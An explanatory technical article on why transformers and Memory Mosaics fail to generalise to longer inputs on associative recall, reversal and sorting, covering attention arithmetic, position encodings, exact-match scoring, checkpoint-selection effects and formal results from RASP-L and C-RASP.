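# Length generalisation of attention mechanisms on associative recall, sorting and reversal

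## How attention works and what a length test asks

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all current language models are transformers. Its central operation is attention, in which each position collects information from other positions. Attention can be applied to sequences of any length, but a transformer that makes no mistakes on short inputs often fails on longer inputs of the same kind. This is a failure of length generalisation, which *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) defines as a model's ability to maintain its performance on sequences much longer than those it was trained on.

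Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that, in practice, a model has to generalise from short sequences because training on long ones can be very slow and long examples are scarce.

Much of the research trains small networks on artificial tasks. Three common tasks are sorting, reversal and associative recall, in which the input pairs keys with values and the network must return the values for certain keys. A program can generate as many examples of each task as needed, at any length, and every example has one right answer. If a network can sort 64 numbers but not 128, something in its computation depends on length. One possible cause is the step where attention turns scores into weights.

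### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and mostly numbers from a small vocabulary in the artificial tasks. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the incoming vector, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

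A layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each run, called a head, has its own learned weights. One head may fetch the previous token while another fetches a token from far back in the sequence.

The transformers in these experiments are decoder-only, meaning they generate output one token at a time and append each new token to the input for the next step. They also use a causal mask, which restricts position i to information from positions 1 to i. During training, the sequence already contains the correct answer, so without the mask the network could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it.

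### One attention step

Each head has three learned matrices. Multiplying the vector at position i by them gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Roughly, the query describes the information to retrieve for position i, the key describes the information available at position i, and the value holds the content itself. The head then works in three steps.

1. It computes an attention score (also called a logit) for every visible position j, that is, every j ≤ i: zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. The dot product is large when query and key point the same way. Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with it.
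2. It turns the list of scores zᵢ into weights: pᵢⱼ = π(zᵢ)ⱼ.
3. It outputs the weighted average of the values: oᵢ = pᵢ₁v₁ + pᵢ₂v₂ + … + pᵢᵢvᵢ.

The function π can be anything that turns scores into non-negative weights with a sum of 1. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, write attention in this general form because their experiments swap one π for another and keep the surrounding network the same. The standard choice is softmax:

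softmax(zᵢ)ⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(zᵢ₁) + exp(zᵢ₂) + … + exp(zᵢᵢ))

Consider an example with three tokens and d = 4, so that √d = 2. Let the third token's query be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √d gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. For simplicity, let each value be a single number.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
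|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.89 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 30 | 2.70 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1 | | 14.2 |

The first token matches best and gets two thirds of the weight. The other two tokens also contribute to the average, so the output is 14.2 instead of 10. Softmax always gives some weight to every visible position because an exponential is never zero. A different π that put all the weight on the highest score would have returned exactly 10 from the same queries, keys and values.

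Adding a fourth visible token, again with a score of 0, lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.61, although the first token's score has not changed. This is a small example of dispersion, the spreading of weight over irrelevant positions as a sequence grows.

### How a head can tell where a token stands

The score formula contains two vectors and no positions. Shuffle the earlier tokens in the example and the weighted average stays the same. That is awkward for a task like reversal, which is entirely about order, so most transformers add a position encoding. Four options recur in the length experiments:

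- NoPE (no position encoding) adds nothing.
- ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, with a different slope for each head.
- RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that position affects the dot product only through the distance between them.
- NAPE gives half the heads NoPE and the other half ALiBi.

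Most readers will have encountered RoPE indirectly. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformers. Vasylenko and colleagues use NAPE by default.

A model with no position encoding (NoPE) can still get information about order from the causal mask. Suppose every sequence begins with the same start token, and one head spreads its weight evenly over all visible tokens. At position i the start token then gets a weight of 1/i, and the feed-forward network can recover i from that number. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a first layer without position encoding can compute absolute positions. The proof does not establish whether training produces such a layer or whether it would still work on longer inputs.

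### Two kinds of model

The first kind of model in the experiments is a very small but otherwise ordinary decoder-only transformer. Vasylenko and colleagues use models with 2 to 10 million trainable numbers, or parameters. The models have two layers for sorting, four for associative recall and six for reversal, and are trained from scratch on 30 to 50 million generated sequences per task. The researchers kept the models shallow so that the experiments would measure the attention method rather than the size of the network. For reversal, however, they added layers until the softmax version could generalise to at least 1.5 times the training length.

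The second kind is Memory Mosaics, an architecture built from associative memories (Zhang, Nolte and colleagues, *Memory Mosaics*, 2025). An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values and, given a new key, estimates the matching value. Memory Mosaics computes this estimate by kernel regression, a statistical method that averages the stored values and gives more weight to those whose keys are close to the new one. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth h and a new key q, the value stored with key kⱼ gets a weight proportional to exp(−‖kⱼ − q‖² / 2h²).

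This is equivalent to softmax attention when all keys have length 1, as they do in Memory Mosaics, which normalises them. For vectors of length 1, ½‖kⱼ − q‖² = 1 − kⱼ · q, so the Gaussian weight equals exp(−1/h²) × exp(kⱼ · q / h²). The first factor is the same for every key and cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1, which leaves a softmax over the scores kⱼ · q / h². *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) starts from this equivalence, since other kernels give other choices of π and Memory Mosaics is a natural place to try them.

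The architecture differs from a transformer in other ways too. Each token's vector acts as the query when the token arrives, then stays in memory as a key. There is no position encoding. Zhang and colleagues describe leaving out position encoding and separate query and key vectors as a bet that their memories can do without these complications. The keys still carry some information about order, because each is an average of the current input and the ones just before it, with less weight on older inputs. Blocks of learned key-value pairs, fixed after training, replace the feed-forward networks.

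Unusually, the value stored for position t depends on the token at t + 1, so each stored pair links a context to the token that followed it. Suppose B follows A in a sequence, and A appears again much later. The second A produces a key close to the first A's key, so the memory returns a value that encodes B. A single layer can do this, whereas a transformer needs at least two. The value for the current position i does not exist until the next token arrives, so the weighted average stops at position i − 1 and does not leak the answer.

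For the length tests, Santos and colleagues use four layers for recall and reversal and two for sorting, with eight heads throughout. For comparison, they also report results for an ordinary transformer, a GPT-2 design with ALiBi. Vasylenko and colleagues use NAPE in their main transformers, so "transformer" refers to different networks in the two papers.

### The length test

In a length test, researchers train the network on sequences of up to 64 tokens, freeze its weights, and measure its accuracy on new sequences of 64 tokens, 128, 256, and so on. The extrapolation factor is the test length divided by the longest training length, so 128 tokens is 2× and 256 is 4×. Vasylenko and colleagues test associative recall at up to 1024×, or about 65,000 tokens, using 1,000 test sequences at each length. On all three tasks, an answer counts as correct only if every token in it is right.

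Almost every network scores 100% on new examples at 64 tokens, so longer inputs are needed to tell them apart. In the sorting experiment with NAPE, the softmax network is perfect at 64 tokens, and so is a network with α-entmax, a function that can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. At 128 tokens the softmax network scores 0% and the α-entmax network 99.3%. Kazemnejad and colleagues found much the same when they varied the position encoding instead. They trained transformers of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, in most cases with lengths up to 20. Accuracy at familiar lengths was perfect or nearly so on most tasks, and the encodings differed mainly on longer inputs.

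For many tasks, theorists can write down weights that solve the problem at every length, but training may never find them, so knowing that a good solution exists does not help much. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the behaviour of trained networks with seven theories of what transformers can do. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy. The researchers think this is partly because predictions of the second kind tend to rest on handcrafted constructions.

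Training on inputs of up to 64 tokens rewards any weights that work at those lengths. Only some of these weights work at every length, and for some tasks they are a tiny subset. For single-layer transformers, Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate what fraction of all weight settings within fixed bounds solves a task on every input of length n. The fraction does not shrink towards zero as n grows if the task is to return the first symbol of a string. For INDEX, the task of returning the symbol at a given position k, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n³, so a tenfold increase in length reduces it a thousandfold.

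The reason lies in the scores. To solve INDEX, the attention score must peak at position k, whatever k is. In their model the score of position k + Δ minus the score of position k equals

Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of trained weights. In the ideal solution the first three are zero and δ is negative, so position k always wins. Suppose, though, that training leaves a minute error of χ = 0.00001, with δ = −1 and the other two at zero. At k = 50 the next position scores about 0.95 below the right one, and the head retrieves the correct symbol. At k = 500 the next position scores about 4 above it. The weights have not changed, but the k² has multiplied the error by a hundred, and no example of length 50 would have exposed it.

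Trained networks behave as this arithmetic suggests. Zhu and Chiang trained INDEX models on lengths up to 51 and chose which version of each to keep without testing on longer inputs. At ten times the training length, accuracy averaged about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. When they redesigned the model so that the k² term no longer grew with length, accuracy rose to 85%. This is good evidence that the term's growth was a real cause of the poor generalisation, at least for this task. However, volume does not predict generalisation perfectly, since models generalised about as well on one version of their majority-vote task as on another whose volume shrinks far more slowly.

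Izzo and colleagues prove, in several simplified settings, that length generalisation occurs when the network's internal behaviour on long sequences can be simulated by its behaviour on short training sequences. The INDEX example fails this condition because the mistake at position 500 has no counterpart at position 50.

Perfect accuracy at the training length is also a poor sign that training is finished. Vasylenko and colleagues report that networks that had reached it still needed much more training, in some cases until the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, had fallen to 10⁻⁸. Results also depend partly on chance. In an experiment on addition with the digits reversed, *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) tracked accuracy during training at lengths up to 16, which the main task covered, and at lengths from 17 to 32, which only related helper tasks covered. Accuracy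 rose quickly and remained stable at the shorter lengths, but at the longer ones it fluctuated during training and varied widely between five runs that differed only in their initial weights.

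## The three tasks and how answers are scored

In the small examples of the three tasks below, each digit is a token. The recall example uses the format of multi-query multi-token associative recall (MQMTAR), which Vasylenko and colleagues introduced and Santos and colleagues later adopted.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| MQMTAR | 4 6 1 7 8 0 5 5 1 3 9 0 0 3 8 1 6 4 2 3 8 2 4 6 | 2 6 4 2 7 8 |
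| Reversal | 7 3 9 3 | 3 9 3 7 |
| Sorting | 7 3 9 3 | 3 3 7 9 |

In the recall example, a 1 separates a key from its value, a 0 is empty space and a 2 marks a query. The input holds three key-value pairs: 46 and 78, 55 and 39, and 38 and 64. It ends with queries for keys 38 and 46. The network must output 64 and 78, in that order, with a 2 in front of each.

### Where the recall task comes from

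Associative recall has a long history in machine learning, but its current form dates from 2023. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which use fixed learned filters to mix information between positions and need less compute. The attention models predicted text better. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could have recalled from earlier in the same text, although these made up only 6.4% of all tokens. For example, if a text has already said that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model can use this to predict "worries" when it next sees "Hakuna Matata means no".

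This was surprising because gated convolutions had solved the existing artificial recall tests perfectly. But those tests were too easy, with a single query always at the same position and typically fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues instead proposed multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which has several queries at varying positions and a large vocabulary.

*Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, 2023) explains why two attention layers are enough for MQAR. Take the input A 3 C 8 A, where the right continuation is 3. The first layer copies every token one position to the right, so the position holding 3 also stores the A before it. In the second layer, the last A attends to that position because of the stored A, and the model outputs 3. Each vector needs room for only two tokens, however long the sequence is.

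MQMTAR makes keys and values two tokens long, so the network has to match two tokens per key and then write out the value in two steps. Vasylenko and colleagues use an alphabet of 256 symbols and ask four queries per sequence. With the delimiters, the answer is 12 tokens long, and 8 of those tokens carry the values. (Anyone rebuilding the task should know that their text gives the query delimiter as 3 and their printed example as 2.)

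### What grows in a longer recall input

Each pair takes up five tokens: two for the key, one for the delimiter and two for the value. Pairs fill 80% of the sequence. At 64 tokens, that is about 51 tokens, or ten pairs. At 65,536 tokens, the longest test, it is about 52,400 tokens, or 10,485 pairs. The answer stays the same size, and only the number of pairs the network should ignore grows.

Vasylenko and colleagues limit the vocabulary of keys and values to "10K". If that means exactly 10,000 different keys, then at the largest number of pairs, 10,485, at least 485 pairs must reuse a key. A query for a key that appears with two different values has no single right answer unless the generator has a rule for such cases.

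This probably did not spoil the test. If the generator drew keys at random with repeats allowed, the key of any given pair would be unique in the sequence only about 35% of the time, and most sequences would contain an ambiguous query. Yet the best network scores 95.3% at this length. The generator may avoid clashes or resolve them, the density may drop in the longest sequences, or "10K" may be a rounded figure. It is also unclear why the description gives a total of 100,000 key-value pairs, when 10,000 keys and 10,000 values could form 100 million.

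With a vocabulary of this size, the keys queried in the long tests are probably familiar, since a network sees each of the 10,000 keys tens of thousands of times over 50 million training sequences. The long tests are harder because so many keys appear at once.

Keys also become harder to tell apart as sequences get longer. If keys are spread evenly over the alphabet, the chance that another key begins with the same token as the queried one is about 3.5% in a sequence with ten pairs. A network that compared only first tokens would find the right pair most of the time. In a sequence with 10,485 pairs, about 40 other keys begin with that token, and this shortcut would rarely find the right pair. Training penalises the shortcut, but only on a small fraction of queries.

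Because the density is fixed, the number of pairs and the distance to the right pair grow together in MQMTAR, so either could cause a failure on long inputs. Other versions of recall can separate the two. Eyuboglu and colleagues held the length at 1,024 tokens and varied the number of pairs from 16 to 256, filling the remaining positions with a fixed token. Recall became worse as pairs were added in RWKV, one of the models without ordinary attention, but not in Llama 2, a transformer. The standard MQAR data in *Memory by Design* (2026) include 256-token sequences with 16, 32 or 64 pairs. The 64-token sequences hold only four pairs, which at two tokens per pair fill an eighth of the sequence, a much smaller share than in MQMTAR.

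### What grows in reversal and sorting

In reversal, the output is as long as the input, and the network must copy each successive token from further back. Suppose a single separator token stands between input and output. The first output token is a copy of the last input token, which is one position back from the separator. With each further output token, the network moves one position to the right and the token to copy is one position further to the left, so the distance grows by 2 each time, reaching 2n − 1 for an input of n tokens.

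In reversal, the longest distance is 127 with 64 tokens. With 128 tokens, it is 255, and half of the distances the network needs never occurred in training. With 512 tokens, seven eighths are new. Recall also involves new distances, but the content of the key identifies the right place, whereas the tokens in reversal are a poor guide to it.

A network could try to reverse a sequence by looking up the token it has just written in the input and taking the token to its left. With a vocabulary of 32 symbols, each symbol occurs about twice in 64 tokens, so there is often more than one candidate. Looking up the last two tokens together works better on short sequences. In a random sequence of 64 tokens, only about two pairs of positions hold the same two-token combination, but at 512 tokens about 127 do. Vasylenko and colleagues chose the small vocabulary so that networks would have to cope with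 more repetition as sequences grow.

Sorting uses the same 32 symbols, but the right answer depends on how many times each symbol appears in the input, not on the order of the symbols. After writing a 3, the network must compare the number of 3s in the input with the number it has already written to decide whether to write another 3 or move on to the next symbol in sorted order that appears in the input.

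As sequences get longer, the symbol counts soon leave the range that training covers. On average each symbol appears twice in 64 tokens, four times in 128, eight times in 256 and 16 times in 512. If the generator draws symbols evenly, only about one symbol in 1,200 appears eight or more times in a sequence of 64, but 40 million training sequences would still contain many such cases. They would most likely contain no symbol that appears 16 times in a sequence. In the experiments of Vasylenko and colleagues, no attention method sorts any sequence of 512 tokens correctly. The lack of such high counts in training may be part of the reason, although nobody has tested this directly.

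An extrapolation factor of 4× means something different in each task. In recall, the answer stays the same size but there are four times as many distractors. In reversal, the output is four times as long, and three quarters of the distances did not occur in training. In sorting, the output is also four times as long, and the counts are four times as high.

### How exact match treats the tasks

Both studies score by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every token is right. This makes long outputs much harder to get right than short ones. If a network gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all m tokens of an output right with probability pᵐ. The table shows pᵐ for three values of p. For recall, m includes only the eight value tokens, because the delimiters always come in the same places.

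| Output | Tokens | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, any input length | 8 | 92.3% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Reversal or sorting, 1× | 64 | 52.6% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| Reversal or sorting, 2× | 128 | 27.6% | 88.0% | 98.7% |
| Reversal or sorting, 8× | 512 | 0.6% | 59.9% | 95.0% |

A network that gets 99.9% of tokens right at every length generalises perfectly by any ordinary standard. Its recall score stays at 99%, but its reversal score falls from 94% at 64 tokens to 60% at 512.

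Published scores can also be converted back to per-token accuracy, assuming errors are independent. The best reversal score at 512 tokens is 56.7%, which implies that 99.89% of tokens are right. It comes from ASEntmax, a version of α-entmax that also learns how to scale the attention scores as inputs grow. Softmax scores 80.2% on recall at 256 times the training length, which implies that about 97.3% of value tokens are right. ASEntmax therefore makes far fewer errors per token despite its lower score. Comparing raw percentages across tasks is a mistake for this reason, and a claim that recall generalises further than reversal depends partly on answer length.

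Even within recall, exact match can make failure look more complete than it is. At 65,536 tokens, softmax gets 3.0% of sequences right, but a sequence counts as right only if all four queries are answered correctly. A network that answered each query independently with about 42% accuracy would get the same score (0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03), whereas guessing among 10,000 values would almost never succeed. A softmax network with this score may therefore still be retrieving a good deal of information.

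Real errors are not independent. The network reads its own earlier output as it writes, so one mistake can cause others. For example, a network that skips a symbol while sorting puts every later symbol in the wrong place. When errors cluster in a few sequences, more sequences are error-free, so exact match is higher than pᵐ for the same average per-token accuracy. The conversions above are therefore rough guides to the size of the effect, and neither study publishes the per-token accuracy on these tasks needed to measure it.

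Newer papers vary in the measure they use. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (Zou, Ren and Liu, 2026) tests recurrent models, which compress their input into a state of fixed size. It trains them on MQAR at 256 tokens and tests them at up to 2,048, and it includes a reversal task called Palindrome. It labels the results of both tasks "accuracy" but those of a separate retrieval test "exact match". The best model reaches 80.74% on Palindrome at 2,048 tokens. If this is accuracy per token, as the label suggests, the exact-match score could be practically zero. The figure may therefore not measure the same thing as the 56.7% for reversal at 512 tokens, although it looks like a better result at a greater length.

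### Training, and choosing which network to report

The two main studies have superficially similar protocols. Where values differ by task, the table gives them for recall, reversal and sorting, in that order. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training.

| | Vasylenko and colleagues | Santos and colleagues |
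|---|---|---|
| Training examples (millions) | 50 / 30 / 40 | 50 / 30 / 40 |
| Layers | 4 / 6 / 2 | 4 / 4 / 2 |
| Heads | 16 / 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Examples per update | 128 | 256 |
| Learning rate | Several tried | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
| Seeds | 3 | 3 |
| Checkpoint | Best on long inputs | No rule stated |
| Published score | Single best run | Mean and maximum |

Vasylenko and colleagues train on lengths from 32 to 64. Santos and colleagues list lengths up to 64 for recall and 64 for reversal and sorting, but their printed reversal example has 42 numbers, so the lengths probably varied there too. They go through the examples once, which takes about 195,000 updates for recall at 256 examples per update. At 128 per update, one pass would take about 390,000. The difference could matter because these networks need long training.

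The last two rows of the table matter most for interpreting the results. Because scores at 64 tokens are near-perfect, they cannot show which checkpoint is best, so Vasylenko and colleagues keep the one that performs best at 8× that length, or 512 tokens. Where no network performed well at 8×, as in sorting, they use 2× or 4× and replace exact match, which would give every checkpoint a score of zero, with BLEU. This measure from machine translation gives partial credit for short runs of tokens shared with the right answer. They then report only the best network from all the runs with different seeds and learning rates.

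Long inputs were therefore used to help choose the network before they were used to test it. For reversal, 8× is both the length used for selection and the longest length with a published score. For sorting, the reported lengths also include those used for selection. Recall is less affected, because its tests extend to 1024×, far beyond the 8× used for selection. Even so, a network chosen for doing well at 512 tokens is more likely than an average one to do well at 1,024.

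A made-up example shows how much selection can raise a score. Suppose a network's accuracy at 512 tokens varies between checkpoints around an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 20 independent checkpoints would then score about 69% on average. The addition experiment with reversed digits showed fluctuations of this kind. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so choosing among 20 real ones would raise the score less, but also choosing among seeds and learning rates would raise it further.

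With 1,000 test sequences, chance in the sample typically moves a score near 50% by only about 1.6 points, so a network that scores 69% really is better at 512 tokens than one that scores 50%. The score doesn't measure how often training produces such a network, or whether someone with only short examples could pick it out. The published results of Vasylenko and colleagues are therefore best read as evidence of what each attention method can achieve when long examples are available for choosing the network.

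Other researchers select checkpoints differently. In its MQAR experiments, *Memory by Design* stops training once accuracy on held-out queries reaches 99% and keeps the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy. Like Zhu and Chiang's INDEX results, these scores give a fairer picture of what training achieves on its own.

Reporting only the best run has a similar effect to choosing the best checkpoint. Santos and colleagues report both the mean and the maximum of three seeds. With normalised ReLU, which sets low scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, recall at 64× has a mean of 31% and a maximum of 94%, so the other two runs must have scored close to zero. On sorting at 2×, 1.5-entmax has a mean of 39% and a maximum of 100%.

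Reporting only the best run favours methods whose results vary widely between runs, so the comparison is uneven even though the same rule applies to every method. Santos and colleagues also take the maximum separately at each length, so the maxima in a table row may come from different networks.

One case that appears in both studies shows how much such details can matter. Each study trained a four-layer transformer with softmax attention and ALiBi on MQMTAR. At 512 tokens, Vasylenko and colleagues report 99.0%, while Santos and colleagues report a mean of 9% over three seeds. Averaging cannot explain the gap, because even the best seed reached only 15%. Checkpoint selection might explain some of it, but so might differences in the number of heads, the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of updates or the underlying design, which follows Gemma 2 in one study and GPT-2 in the other.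 Neither study varies these one at a time.

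## Telling a memorised pattern from an algorithm that works at any length

A length-agnostic algorithm is one fixed set of weights that computes the right answer at every length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, point out that a transformer without position encoding defines a function on inputs of any length. The model therefore generalises to longer inputs if training on short ones selects a function that is also right on the longer ones.

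Instead of an algorithm that works at any length, a network can learn a rule tied to particular positions. Researchers often call this memorisation, but the network cannot memorise whole inputs, because there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to fill 64 positions with 32 symbols and training covers at most 50 million of them. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) note in *Born a Transformer* that a transformer can copy strings of a fixed length if its weights hard-code which positions match. Longer strings would need a larger model, so such a network has no rule for lengths beyond those in training.

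### Right at 16×, wrong at 64×

Suppose a network trained on inputs of up to 64 tokens answers correctly up to 1,024 tokens (16×) but wrongly at 4,096 (64×). By the strict definition, it has not learned a length-agnostic algorithm. This could happen in three quite different ways.

The network may have learned only links between particular positions, rather than an algorithm. This is the least likely explanation, because such a network should fail soon after 64 tokens.

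A model that fails on longer inputs may have learned the right algorithm but with too small a gap between the right position's attention score and the others. A head can give the right position the highest score at every length and still return a mix of values, because softmax puts more total weight on the other positions as the input grows.

The network may instead have learned a shortcut that works only up to some length. In reversal, for example, it could apply the lookup described earlier to the last four tokens it has written. With 32 symbols, about 99.8% of random 64-token sequences contain no repeated four-token combination, so training would hardly ever penalise this shortcut. At 1,024 tokens, 61% of sequences still have no such repeat, but at 4,096 almost none do.

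A shortcut like this is also an algorithm, but for a narrower task. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) uses such lookups in a construction for inputs in which no run of n tokens is repeated. Random sequences are very likely to meet this condition up to a length that grows exponentially with n.

A 64-token input built to repeat a four-token combination can distinguish these explanations. The shortcut would fail on it even at the training length, but a network that only lacks margin should handle it. If margin is the problem, the right position should still have the highest score at 4,096 tokens, and concentrating the attention weights should restore accuracy without retraining.

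Zhou and colleagues ran tests of this sort on a counting task, in which a network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and writes 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. They fed trained networks random numbers instead of a correct count and checked each rule of the expected algorithm separately. The networks nearly always started with the right number and added 1 to the previous number, even at new lengths. Their mistakes were missing the end of a long count or writing the end marker too early. These networks had learned most of the algorithm, which an exact-match score alone would not show.

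The strict definition also excludes most softmax networks. With bounded scores, the attention weight on any single position shrinks towards zero as the input grows, so no network with finite parameters can retrieve one token reliably at every length. Theorists get around this in different ways. Zhou and colleagues, for example, allow infinite parameters, though they do not expect perfect generalisation in practice. It is therefore more useful to ask first whether a network's procedure would be correct with ideal arithmetic, and then up to what length it works with real arithmetic.

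### An algorithm for each task

In MQMTAR, each input has four queries of three tokens each. If the output directly follows the input, the answer to a query starts exactly 12 tokens after the query, whatever the length of the input. An attention algorithm can use this:

1. Early heads copy the preceding three tokens into each position, so that the position with the first value token also stores its key and the delimiter.
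2. When the network writes an answer, a head looks back a fixed distance and fetches the queried key.
3. Another head finds the position whose stored key matches.
4. The network reads the first value token there, then repeats the match for the second.

Only the third step gets harder as the input grows, because there are more keys to compare.

For reversal, the direct algorithm uses positions:

1. Find the separator between input and output.
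2. Count the tokens already written. Call this number t.
3. Go to the position t + 1 places to the left of the separator and copy its token.

With the input 7 3 9 3 and the output 3 9 so far, t is 2, so the network copies the token three places to the left of the separator, which is a 3. This is hard because the same weights must turn any value of t into the right position, including values that never occurred in training.

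If no token repeats, the network can reverse a sequence without counting, by finding the last token it wrote in the input and copying the token to its left. Veitsman and colleagues call a head that does this an anti-induction head. The better-known induction head also finds an earlier copy of the current token, but copies the token to its right.

The sorting algorithm uses the comparison of counts described earlier. It repeats the last symbol while the input holds more copies of it than the output, then moves to the next larger symbol in the input, and stops when there is none. If the input has no duplicates, only the move to the next larger symbol is needed. Zhou and colleagues write this move as a one-line program that picks the smallest token in the context greater than the current one. Given 7 3 9 3, this program would output 3 7 9, omitting one 3. It suffices for their sorting experiment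 because they drew the numbers without repeats.

Duplicates also make sorting sensitive to small numerical errors. Attention computes averages, so when a head spreads its weight evenly over i tokens, one extra copy of a symbol changes the average by only 1/i. This is about 0.8% near the end of sorting 64 tokens and about 0.1% for 512 tokens. A network could therefore follow the right procedure and still miscount the copies.

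### RASP-L: is there a short program?

RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. Zhou and colleagues restricted it to operations that they expected transformers to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. A RASP-L program has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot add positions or divide them by two. Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

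- A single transformer can solve the task at all lengths.
- The solution can be written in RASP-L.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The third condition concerns shortcuts. In the counting task, networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all, but those trained on lengths from 1 to at least 60 were nearly perfect on lengths up to 150.

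Copying distinct tokens has a short RASP-L program that works like an induction head. Networks trained on up to 40 tokens copied 50 distinct tokens perfectly. Networks failed to generalise when the strings contained only two different symbols, as the conjecture predicts, because lining up the output with the input then requires arithmetic on positions. Sorting distinct numbers generalised well to 50 tokens after training on 35 or more. These results are medians over 20 runs, but the sorting tests were at most about 1.4 times the training length, far less than the 64 times used in the recall tests.

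Sorting with duplicates is less clear-cut. RASP-L programs cannot compare the results of two separate counting operations, which rules out the most obvious way to write the algorithm above. It seems possible to write a longer program that first relabels the output symbols so that one operation counts both parts of the sequence. Zhou and colleagues did not test this version.

The conjecture does not predict how far a network will generalise, and finding the shortest program for a task may be practically impossible. A more basic objection is that training may not easily find a short program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) grants that a small transformer might find one by chance, but argues that large, randomly initialised transformers tend to mix many computations together.

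If the fixed number of layers is the obstacle, repeating layers should help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs with loops for copying, addition and parity (deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s). Networks that repeat their layers more times on longer inputs generalised better on such tasks than the baseline.

### C-RASP: a proof under ideal training

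RASP-L is only partly formal, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced it with an extended version of C-RASP, a language built around counting. Its programs can count the positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false statements. The only information about position they can use is repeating patterns, such as odd and even positions, and short fixed distances, such as one place back.

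The main theorem is about an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens and picks one that is nearly as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some length N₀, any transformer chosen this way is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens.

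The proof uses a counting argument. Because the algorithms' complexity is bounded, the learner can only choose from a finite set of them. Each incorrect algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once training covers the largest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training, by contrast, uses a sample of inputs and does not search for the simplest solution. The theorem covers networks with learned position vectors or none, but not ALiBi or RoPE, and it assumes that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length. It gives no value for N₀, so it cannot show that 64 tokens are enough. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) bounds the sufficient training length for a class of two-layer C-RASP programs on binary inputs. For programs with K heads and whole-number parameters no larger than T, the bound is T raised to a power that grows in proportion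 to K. For networks with eight or more heads per layer, such a bound offers little assurance that 64 tokens are enough.

The theory also explains why repeated tokens make reversal hard. Suppose Alice sees the first half of a sequence and Bob sees the second. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm their theorem covers, Bob can compute everything in his half if Alice sends him just C log N bits about her N tokens, where C does not depend on N. This is because attention heads can divide tokens into only a fixed number of groups, and Alice can send one summary per group.

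However, Bob needs all of Alice's tokens to write them out. With 32 symbols, each token carries 5 bits, so 64 tokens need 320 bits and 512 tokens need 2,560. The number of bits grows eightfold, while log N grows by only half. No fixed C is enough for all lengths, so copying arbitrary strings has no C-RASP program. Veitsman and colleagues apply the same argument to reversal. If tokens never repeat, both tasks have C-RASP programs based on the lookups described above.

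A guarantee for strings without repeats must account for the size of the alphabet, since an alphabet of 100 symbols allows no such string longer than 100. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes guarantees for C-RASP and a variant, C\*-RASP, in which the training inputs can grow in length, vocabulary or both.

Recall with distinct keys is also expressible. If a key appears twice with different values, whether recall is expressible depends on which value counts as correct. Veitsman and colleagues prove that C-RASP can retrieve the token after the first occurrence of a query but not after the last. This could matter for MQMTAR at 65,536 tokens, where some keys may have to repeat. If the generator treats the most recent pair as correct, the guarantee doesn't cover the task.

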